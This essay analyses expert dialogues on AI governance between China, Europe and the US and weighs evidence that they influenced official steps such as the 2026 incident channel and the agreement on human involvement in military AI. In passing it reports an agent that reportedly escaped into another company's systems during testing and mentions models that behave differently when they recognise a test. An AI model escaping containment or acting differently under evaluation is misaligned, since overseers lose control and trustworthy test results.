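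Three of the five meetings took place in Europe, but the four founders work in North America and China. The Europeans who signed in Venice included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee that writes European technical standards for AI. Someone in Hallensleben's position can put an idea directly into European rules, so a few well-chosen participants may matter more than a full delegation.

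The Chinese participants overlap with those in other dialogues. Fu Ying and Xue Lan, for example, both signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements.

IDAIS does not fit neatly into Track II either. An executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, signed the Venice statement, which would make that meeting Track 1.5 under the stricter definition. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed both the Venice and Beijing statements. His institute has since published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has a different purpose from the IDAIS statements. It lists research that scientists should do, such as assessing the risk of losing control of a system. Researchers can start this work without waiting for a government to adopt the list.

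### Lawyers with a narrow subject

The Sino-European Expert Working Group on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace held its fifth annual meeting in Suzhou on 29–31 October 2025. According to EU Cyber Direct, four institutions ran it: the EU Institute for Security Studies, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations and Xiamen University. EU Cyber Direct lists the same four for the previous meeting, in Rome in September 2024, with LUISS university as host.

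The lawyers worked through case studies at both meetings. In Rome they discussed countermeasures, jurisdiction, interference in other states' affairs and the protection of critical infrastructure. In Suzhou they moved on to attribution, prepositioning, the flow of data across borders and the role of international law in cyber diplomacy.

A hypothetical case shows how these subjects are connected. An attack shuts down a port's computers. The port's government blames a neighbouring state and responds with a countermeasure, a normally illegal act that a state may use in response to another state's illegal act. If the neighbour was innocent, the countermeasure is itself illegal. The government therefore needs accurate attribution, which means establishing who carried out the attack and whether a state was responsible.

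Suppose the neighbour had prepositioned code, hiding it in the port's computers months before and never activating it. The code has damaged nothing, and it might be there for spying or for use in a future war. Lawyers can debate whether this already violates the port state's sovereignty without accusing anybody of a real intrusion.

With a narrow subject, participants can return to a problem from a new direction. They can also state their disagreements more precisely, as in the case about a crowd-sourced cyberattack that Delerue and Yang described. Both are harder in a dialogue that covers military software, terrorism and shared safety standards.

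Because the participating institutions are fixed, the dialogue can continue when individuals leave. If a professor leaves Xiamen University, the university can send a colleague and still has the papers from earlier meetings. Each side also has a think tank, which on the European side is an EU agency, that can prepare the next round and talk to officials. The group also includes a Geneva organisation, so it has not had to choose between a mediator and a European partner.

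Even with these advantages, the public record can be poor. EU Cyber Direct's notices for the Rome and Suzhou meetings list the subjects discussed but give no conclusions, much like CISS's shorter readouts. The notices also describe the discussions as theoretical, and agreement on legal theory would not settle what a navy or an intelligence service should do next.

The notices do not list AI as a subject, but the London statement suggests that AI will make attribution harder. Investigators have often treated a very sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it. If small groups can now carry out such attacks with a capable model, sophistication is weaker evidence of state involvement. A government that does not adjust might retaliate against a state for an attack by a few criminals.

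The China–Europe AI series could copy this design with an equally narrow question, such as what a navy must tell another state after firing on a civilian ship. One Chinese and one European institution could prepare cases between meetings. HD would still be useful as host, particularly if the two sides were disagreeing about a real incident at the time.

### The EU-funded think tank exchange

The European Union pays for a broader set of talks, the EU & China Think-Tank Exchanges. The European Policy Centre in Brussels coordinates them, with partners including the Egmont Institute in Belgium, the Elcano Royal Institute in Spain and the Center for China and Globalization (CCG) in Beijing. By December 2025 the project had held 30 events. Policymakers as well as experts take part, so some events may be closer to Track 1.5.

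*EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV* (Di Carlo, 2025) collects 12 papers on six subjects, with one Chinese and one European paper on each. In the last pair, on AI and digital regulation, CCG wrote about national security and cross-border data flows, while Rebecca Arcesati wrote about cooperation on governing the most advanced models. Another pair covers confidence-building measures between China and the EU more generally.

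The editors treated the papers as independent opinions, changed little, and deliberately kept differences in terminology and emphasis. This format avoids the CISS–HD summary's use of anonymous "participants". It also takes less work than parallel glossaries, and nobody has to sign a joint text. But two papers printed side by side may not address each other's arguments, as the titles of the two AI papers suggest.

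The exchange is also more open about its ties to governments. The volume names the EU as its funder, with a disclaimer that the funding does not imply endorsement, and the EU's ambassador to China wrote the foreword. On the Chinese side, the core group includes the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, which took part in the China–Europe AI talks, and the foreign ministry's think tank. European officials who fund and attend the exchange will probably hear about its ideas without a separate briefing. They may be less interested in military AI, which is mainly a national matter.

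### Smaller channels between researchers

Some contacts between Chinese and European researchers aim at joint work rather than dialogue. According to Liu Chao Lab, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge launched the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance in 2025, at a conference of an alliance of scientific organisations linked to China's Belt and Road programme. Zeng has also signed three IDAIS statements. A research network can let younger scientists get to know each other over months of work, which a two-day meeting of senior people cannot. The Belt and Road link may attract researchers from developing countries but make some European universities wary.

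CISS has also worked with European institutions without HD. In July 2025 it co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Concordia AI lists two Oxford groups and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, among the other hosts. Participants came from China, Europe, the Americas and other parts of Asia, and met under the Chatham House rule. The subject was close to the contact points and incident reports that the China–Europe experts had discussed in Munich five months earlier. The Oxford groups could give CISS a European research partner, which it lacks in the talks with HD.

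## How expert talks reach governments, and what evidence there is of influence

In September 2026, the Chinese and American governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Three weeks earlier, Xiao Qian of CISS had proposed in an article that the two governments name emergency contact points for AI. Nothing on the public record connects the article to the agreement. Other experts had suggested something similar that year, hotlines are more than sixty years old, and the push for the channel came from the American treasury secretary.

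### Contact is easier to show than influence

An idea from an unofficial meeting can reach a government by several routes, and each would leave different traces.

| Route | What would show contact | What would show influence |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings and memos | A dated memo, or an official who confirms the meeting | A government text that repeats an unusual idea from the memo, or an official who credits it |
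| Participants who take or leave government jobs | Their career dates | Records of a participant arguing in office for an idea the government did not yet hold |
| Officials who attend as observers | A list of those present | A later change in a ministry's position that the observer attributes to the meeting |
| Experts who speak at UN meetings | A programme or recording | A delegation that takes up the expert's proposal in its own statement or draft |

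The China–Europe series has left some evidence of contact with governments but no public evidence of influence on them. CISS does research for Chinese ministries, and Xiao has spoken at the UN. The hosts have recommended inviting officials as observers but have not reported that any attended. They have not published a memo to a government either, though confidential ones may well exist.

Timing is weak evidence of influence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a dialogue influenced an agreement. If it did, the experts must have raised the idea before the governments agreed on it. But experts raise most popular ideas eventually, so they might also have come first in 90% of the cases where they had no influence. Learning that they came first should then raise the estimate only to about 22%. An unusual phrase that appears in both an expert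 paper and the agreement would be much stronger evidence. If such a match were ten times as likely when the experts had influence as when they did not, it would raise the estimate from 20% to about 71%.

Even when experts and officials use the same phrase, the experts may have taken it from the government. Li Qiang took one of his types of "loss of control" from a Chinese government framework, so a Chinese diplomat who used similar language might have read the same document. Ideas have also passed from governments to experts in other documented cases. China's disarmament ambassador has briefed CISS's experts, and HD said that issues from its meeting with officials from 12 states fed into the China–Europe dialogue.

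### Pugwash and the 1972 missile treaty

The best historical evidence that unofficial talks can influence governments comes from the Pugwash conferences, private meetings between scientists from both sides of the Cold War that began in 1957. The most impressive result they may have contributed to is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain almost undefended against each other's missiles.

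The United States and the Soviet Union both had reason to want limits on missile defences, because a defence is most useful to the side that attacks first. Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 missiles and the United States has a defence that can stop 90. If the Soviet Union attacks first, 910 missiles get through and the defence hardly matters. If the United States attacks first and destroys 900 of the missiles, the Soviet Union has only 100 left to fire back, and 10 get through. Soviet planners who noticed this would build more missiles, and in a crisis they might fire early for fear of losing them.

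In early 1964 Jack Ruina, who had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. The Soviet participants were sceptical at first, because defending cities seemed obviously good to them. Three years later, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin still reacted angrily when Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, urged limits on missile defences at a summit in New Jersey. By the middle of 1968, the Soviet government had agreed to discuss such limits. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two defended sites, with up to 100 interceptors per site.

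*The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the thinking behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to a fairly small community of American scientists and strategists. The Kennedy administration adopted many of their ideas and hired some of them. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union through Pugwash, other exchanges and official negotiations. Jerome Wiesner, for example, attended the Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later. Henry Kissinger also took part in Pugwash meetings before he became Richard Nixon's national security adviser and helped to negotiate the treaty.

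Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) looked more closely at the Soviet side, using documents and witnesses that became available after the Cold War. He argues that contacts with American scientists helped change Soviet policy, and that each country's political system affected how scientists could influence policy. Few Soviet scientists could reach the leadership, but those who did had no parliament to persuade. Many more American scientists could get a hearing in Washington, but they had to compete with opponents who had the same access.

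The Soviet leaders also had reasons to sign that did not depend on scientists. Their defence system around Moscow was expensive and had technical problems, and the American Senate had just funded a rival system that would probably have better technology. New missiles with several warheads would make any defence easier to overwhelm. The Soviet arsenal had also grown large enough for the leaders to accept limits without locking in a weak position. McNamara had put the argument to Kosygin directly, so it would have reached Moscow without Pugwash.

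These explanations account well for when Moscow changed its mind. Soviet leaders might have signed the treaty out of fear of American technology alone, so their signing does not prove that they came to believe the theory. Still, Pugwash and related meetings had given Soviet scientists several years to examine a counterintuitive argument, and some of those scientists could explain it to officials. The meetings probably made the idea familiar and credible, and cost and the military balance probably determined when leaders acted on it.

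The AI dialogues have not yet produced an equally distinctive idea. Officials can think of a hotline, or of keeping people in charge of weapons, without help from experts, so any expert influence is much harder to detect. Evangelista also had the advantage of writing more than 25 years after the treaty. Similar evidence about CISS and HD may not be available until archives open, and some Chinese archives may never open.

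His point about political systems does apply to China and Europe. A Chinese expert has few channels to government, but one of them may reach the people who make the decisions. A European expert can approach many ministries and parliaments in several countries, but has to persuade each one separately.

### The official US–China talks

The Chinese and American governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Ryan Hass, who had left government by then, called it "shambolic" on the Brookings podcast. He thought the diplomats had prepared poorly, so the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. Hass co-hosts a dialogue that could help with such preparation, so he has some interest in this diagnosis, but it does not reflect well on his own work either, because American and Chinese experts had already been meeting for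 more than four years. If he is right, either the officials did not use what those experts had learned about each other's views, or it did not help.

Timing can be an especially misleading sign of influence. The second China–Europe round, an online afternoon session in which experts discussed military decision-support software, took place the day before the Geneva meeting. It could not plausibly have set the Americans' agenda for the next day, but promotional material could make the two events look connected.

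Six months later, Xi and Biden agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings–CISS group had already discussed AI and nuclear weapons, so its members may have helped Chinese officials become comfortable with the subject. But the United States had adopted the same position for its own weapons in 2022 and wanted other nuclear powers to follow, so expert dialogue is not needed to explain why it agreed. No Chinese official has publicly explained why China did.

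Official US-China talks on AI then lapsed until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official conversation. Track II talks continued throughout that gap and kept experts in contact, but they did not get officials talking again quickly.

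Events in AI probably had more influence than expert talks. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), high-level concern grew in both the United States and China after the American company Anthropic released its Mythos model, which had unprecedented cyberattack abilities, in April 2026. Xiao also mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped into another company's systems during testing. Leaders who read about such incidents can see without a think tank's help that they could cross borders. Think tanks may still have a smaller but useful role in helping leaders work out what to do.

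### The incident channel

On Sunday 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) describes those present as economic officials. China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

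An expert briefing only helps if it reaches the right office. The American team in the Brookings–CISS dialogue has strong connections to the Pentagon and the White House's foreign-policy staff, but Bessent runs the Treasury. CISS lists the Chinese foreign and finance ministries among its clients, but not the commerce ministry. Experts who had spent years getting to know diplomats and defence officials may have found that trade negotiators were now handling their subject.

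The leaders approved the plan later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the two countries established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and agreed to create an incident channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A faster military line could be more useful than the AI channel for an incident like the misidentified fishing boat, because the officers involved may not know at first that software caused it.

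The two governments described the agreement in different words. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. *Urgent* (2026), a short notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the same dialogue as one on "artificial intelligence". Experts from the two countries had spent years on parallel definitions, but there is no sign that this work affected the choice of name.

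Neither the US nor China has publicly defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be and what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026) made a similar point in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Experts could still have some influence on the definition. Xiao suggested covering major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by advanced models, serious AI-enabled cyberattacks, failures that affect critical infrastructure, and newly discovered vulnerabilities. If the governments later publish a list with the same five categories, that would be better evidence of influence than the creation of the channel, though still not proof.

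*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) describes advice that some American experts gave at a Brookings event on 6 October. Kyle Chan recommended "selective sharing", in which the governments would begin with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and add more over time. This is a reasonable way to start a channel because it would avoid a long negotiation about what each side must disclose. But each government could still withhold the incidents that the other most wanted to hear about, so selective sharing would be a poor way to judge whether the channel works.

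Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted the United States and China to compare ways of testing AI models, including models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The following month, Bessent said the dialogue in Shenzhen would include sharing testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sheehan may have had some influence on this, but comparing tests is one of the most common suggestions in the field. The leaders had agreed on the alert channel before the October event, so on that point the experts were commenting on a decision officials had already made.

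### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at a summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways, and they are not equivalent:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
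- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version would cover the officer in the ship scenario, because firing warning shots at a fishing boat is a military decision. The second might not, because a few warning shots are hardly a major action, although they could lead to one. Under the third version, a general could order an operation and then let software choose every target, because a person would have been involved in the launch. None of the three specifies what the person must know or how much time they must have to decide, and the two glossaries differ on these points. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a week later that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

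The Shenzhen agreement goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and addresses a subject that Chinese experts have discussed for years with both Americans and Europeans, so some indirect influence is plausible. Bessent mentioned none of the experts' more specific ideas, such as requiring confirmation just before a strike. If the expert talks contributed anything, it seems to have been the general principle, which was also the part that governments were most likely to reach on their own.

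| Official step | Earlier expert work | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Government meeting, May 2024 | Brookings–CISS talks since 2019 | The leaders had agreed in November 2023 to hold such a meeting |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Brookings–CISS discussion of AI and nuclear weapons | American policy since 2022 |
| Agreement to restart talks, May 2026 | Joint essays on misuse; the Munich round | Alarm about AI-enabled hacking |
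| Incident channel, September 2026 | Proposals by Chan, Qi Haotian and Xiao | Real AI incidents; older hotlines; Bessent's efforts |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Glossaries and discussions of human control | The 2024 nuclear statement |

No government has publicly credited an expert dialogue with any of these steps. Several people in the middle column knew officials and could easily have briefed them, so influence can't be ruled out. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If that meeting produces a detailed document on incidents, outsiders could compare it with the experts' proposals.

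### Europe has had fewer official talks to influence

The European Union and China discussed AI in their official digital dialogue in September 2023. HD and CISS did not hold their planning meeting until October, so their dialogue cannot have influenced the official one. The official meeting may have encouraged the unofficial one, since CISS and HD spent part of October comparing how China and the EU govern AI. There appears to be no public record of a later official EU–China dialogue on AI, though officials may have raised the subject at other meetings.

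China and the UK held a government dialogue on AI in May 2025, three months after a professor from Edinburgh spoke at the fourth China–Europe round. The timing alone does not show that the round influenced the government dialogue. The UK had invited China to its AI Safety Summit in 2023 and had its own AI institute, so British officials already had reasons to talk to Beijing and people to advise them.

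The military AI summits are a harder test of influence because they produced texts that governments could accept or reject. CISS's experts attended the 2024 summit in Seoul, and Xiao spoke at the one in Spain in February 2026. China declined to endorse the outcome both times. If the experts hoped to bring Beijing closer to these texts, they failed. They may not have had that aim, because China officially favours rules made through the United Nations, and a CISS expert would have taken a risk by campaigning against that position abroad. The United States also stayed out of the 2026 declaration, despite having a far larger community of independent experts, so experts' closeness to the state cannot fully explain why governments decline to endorse these texts.

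HD has a clearer connection to the Seoul summit than to any government talks between China and Europe. Its forecasting exercises before the summit are a documented case of contact with an official process, but that contact came from working directly with the officials, not from passing on the results of its China–Europe dialogue.

Xiao and Ambassador Shen Jian spoke on the same day at the UN's informal consultations in June 2026. Shen's position on human control resembles the Chinese experts' glossary, but the glossary drew on government papers, so the resemblance is mainly evidence that the experts had represented their government's view accurately. Showing influence would require a proposal that began with the experts, such as a procedure for slowing down decisions, and later appeared in a national statement.

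Xiao and R. David Edelman also appeared together at the UNIDIR conference that followed, which Hass called "a powerful visual". It may have shown diplomats from smaller countries that Chinese and American experts can discuss military AI in public, even while their governments could not agree on much. No Chinese and European experts have made a similar joint appearance to present the China–Europe dialogue's work to the UN.

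The new US–China channel does little for Europe in the meantime. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, welcomed dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". An official with that view is unlikely to want the EU added to the channel. If software on a Chinese ship mistook a Danish trawler for a threat, the agreement would not give the Danish government anyone to call. That leaves CISS and HD to work out whom a European government would contact in such an incident, because the United States and China have no reason to do it for them.

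### Experts without a mandate

Hass said he had met scepticism about Track II both inside and outside government. Officials can reasonably ask why they should care what people without authority have agreed. Edelman replied that these groups only explore where policies might overlap, and he saw governments' "total deniability" as an advantage. He did not think a Track II dialogue could ever have better access than official talks, and hoped only that it would supply better ideas.

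Edelman compared this with a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity that he had taken part in, whose conclusions governments were also free to ignore. The comparison slightly overstates Track II's standing with governments. Governments choose the members of such UN groups, which report through an official process, so a minister who ignores their findings at least knows that they exist.

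Deniability also makes it very hard for outsiders to tell a successful dialogue from a useless one, because a government can use an idea without admitting where it came from. Edelman's argument is a good reason for governments to allow these talks, but it is not evidence that they have worked. A donor who wants proof of results may be asking for something the format is designed to hide.

A related complaint is that Chinese experts are too close to the state to offer anything but its views. Soviet scientists also needed official approval to attend the Pugwash conferences, yet some still seem to have brought new ideas home, which partly answers the complaint. Chan said at the Brookings event that a "green light from the top" matters in China, even if the first official talks are limited. If he is right, the autonomy dilemma is especially difficult for Chinese scholars.

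Xiao's September article shows roughly how much freedom such an expert may have. As one would expect, she criticises Washington for expanding sanctions while asking for dialogue. But she also writes that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed talks and had left the Americans to shape much of the discussion. This criticism is mild, and China would benefit if Beijing listened, but it goes further than a spokesperson would.

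### Talk instead of action

Governments can also use talks to appear active, since a leader can announce a dialogue on AI incidents without making any weapon safer. However, the events of November 2026 do not suggest that talks have softened US policy towards China. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips in the same week that Trump met Xi, and Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their technological lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

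Xiao recommends avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue and talking less about strategic rivalry. She thinks this would create the minimum of confidence that officials need. Someone who thinks chip restrictions protect American security would see such restraint as giving up something concrete in return for a meeting. A short delay seems worthwhile only if the meeting has a specific purpose, such as agreeing on what counts as an incident.

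James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, gave a different reason for keeping talks modest. He said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. If arms control is not feasible, talks about standards do not displace it. But this argument applies only to international agreements. Each navy can test its own software and slow down its own officers while the experts talk, so a dialogue does not justify delaying those steps.

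Xiao writes that many of the technical issues are already under discussion in IDAIS and various Track II dialogues, and that the main obstacles are political. If she is right, more good ideas alone will not change much. The experts' best hope is to have a usable proposal ready when leaders suddenly want one, as they did in September 2026. A general statement about shared risks would have been little help to an official with a few weeks to draft an incident procedure.

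### What the other side can learn

Experts may give away information that their country's rivals can use. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who worked on export controls in Beijing, sees this as a reason to talk. Chow reports that Chu valued dialogue with Chinese officials because it showed where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded or failed. Chu asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

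She was speaking about official dialogue, but a Chinese security officer who read this would probably examine the next unofficial invitation more closely too. Her argument reassures Americans by confirming what the Chinese side fears. Guest and Williams's rule about avoiding unpublished technical information reduces this danger but does not remove it, because Americans can learn something about how good Chinese systems are even from reassuring news, such as that Chinese engineers test them carefully.

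The experts also face personal risks. Xiao wants scientists to be able to disagree openly without political, regulatory or reputational trouble for themselves or their employers, or later difficulty travelling. She suggests meeting online or in third countries. A Swiss mediator is useful for this reason, but a meeting in Geneva or Munich cannot protect a Chinese engineer from questions at home or a European engineer from visa problems later.

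### Success stories written by the organisers

The organisers write most of the public record, and they have reason to make their dialogues look worthwhile. CISS and HD do not claim in their summary to have changed any government's policy, and Hass has admitted that some meetings were fruitless. This candour makes the organisers more believable, but it cannot replace an account from someone who received their advice.

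The influence of these private talks could still be documented later. HD and CISS could keep dated copies of their memos and release them after ten years, without revealing who said what in the meetings. They could also ask a researcher neither of them pays to interview officials in China and several European capitals, including officials who ignored the advice. Some would refuse, and others would misremember or take credit for themselves. Even so, a 2025 memo with an unusual proposal, together with an official who remembered reading it, would be better evidence of influence than the public has for any of the AI dialogues today.
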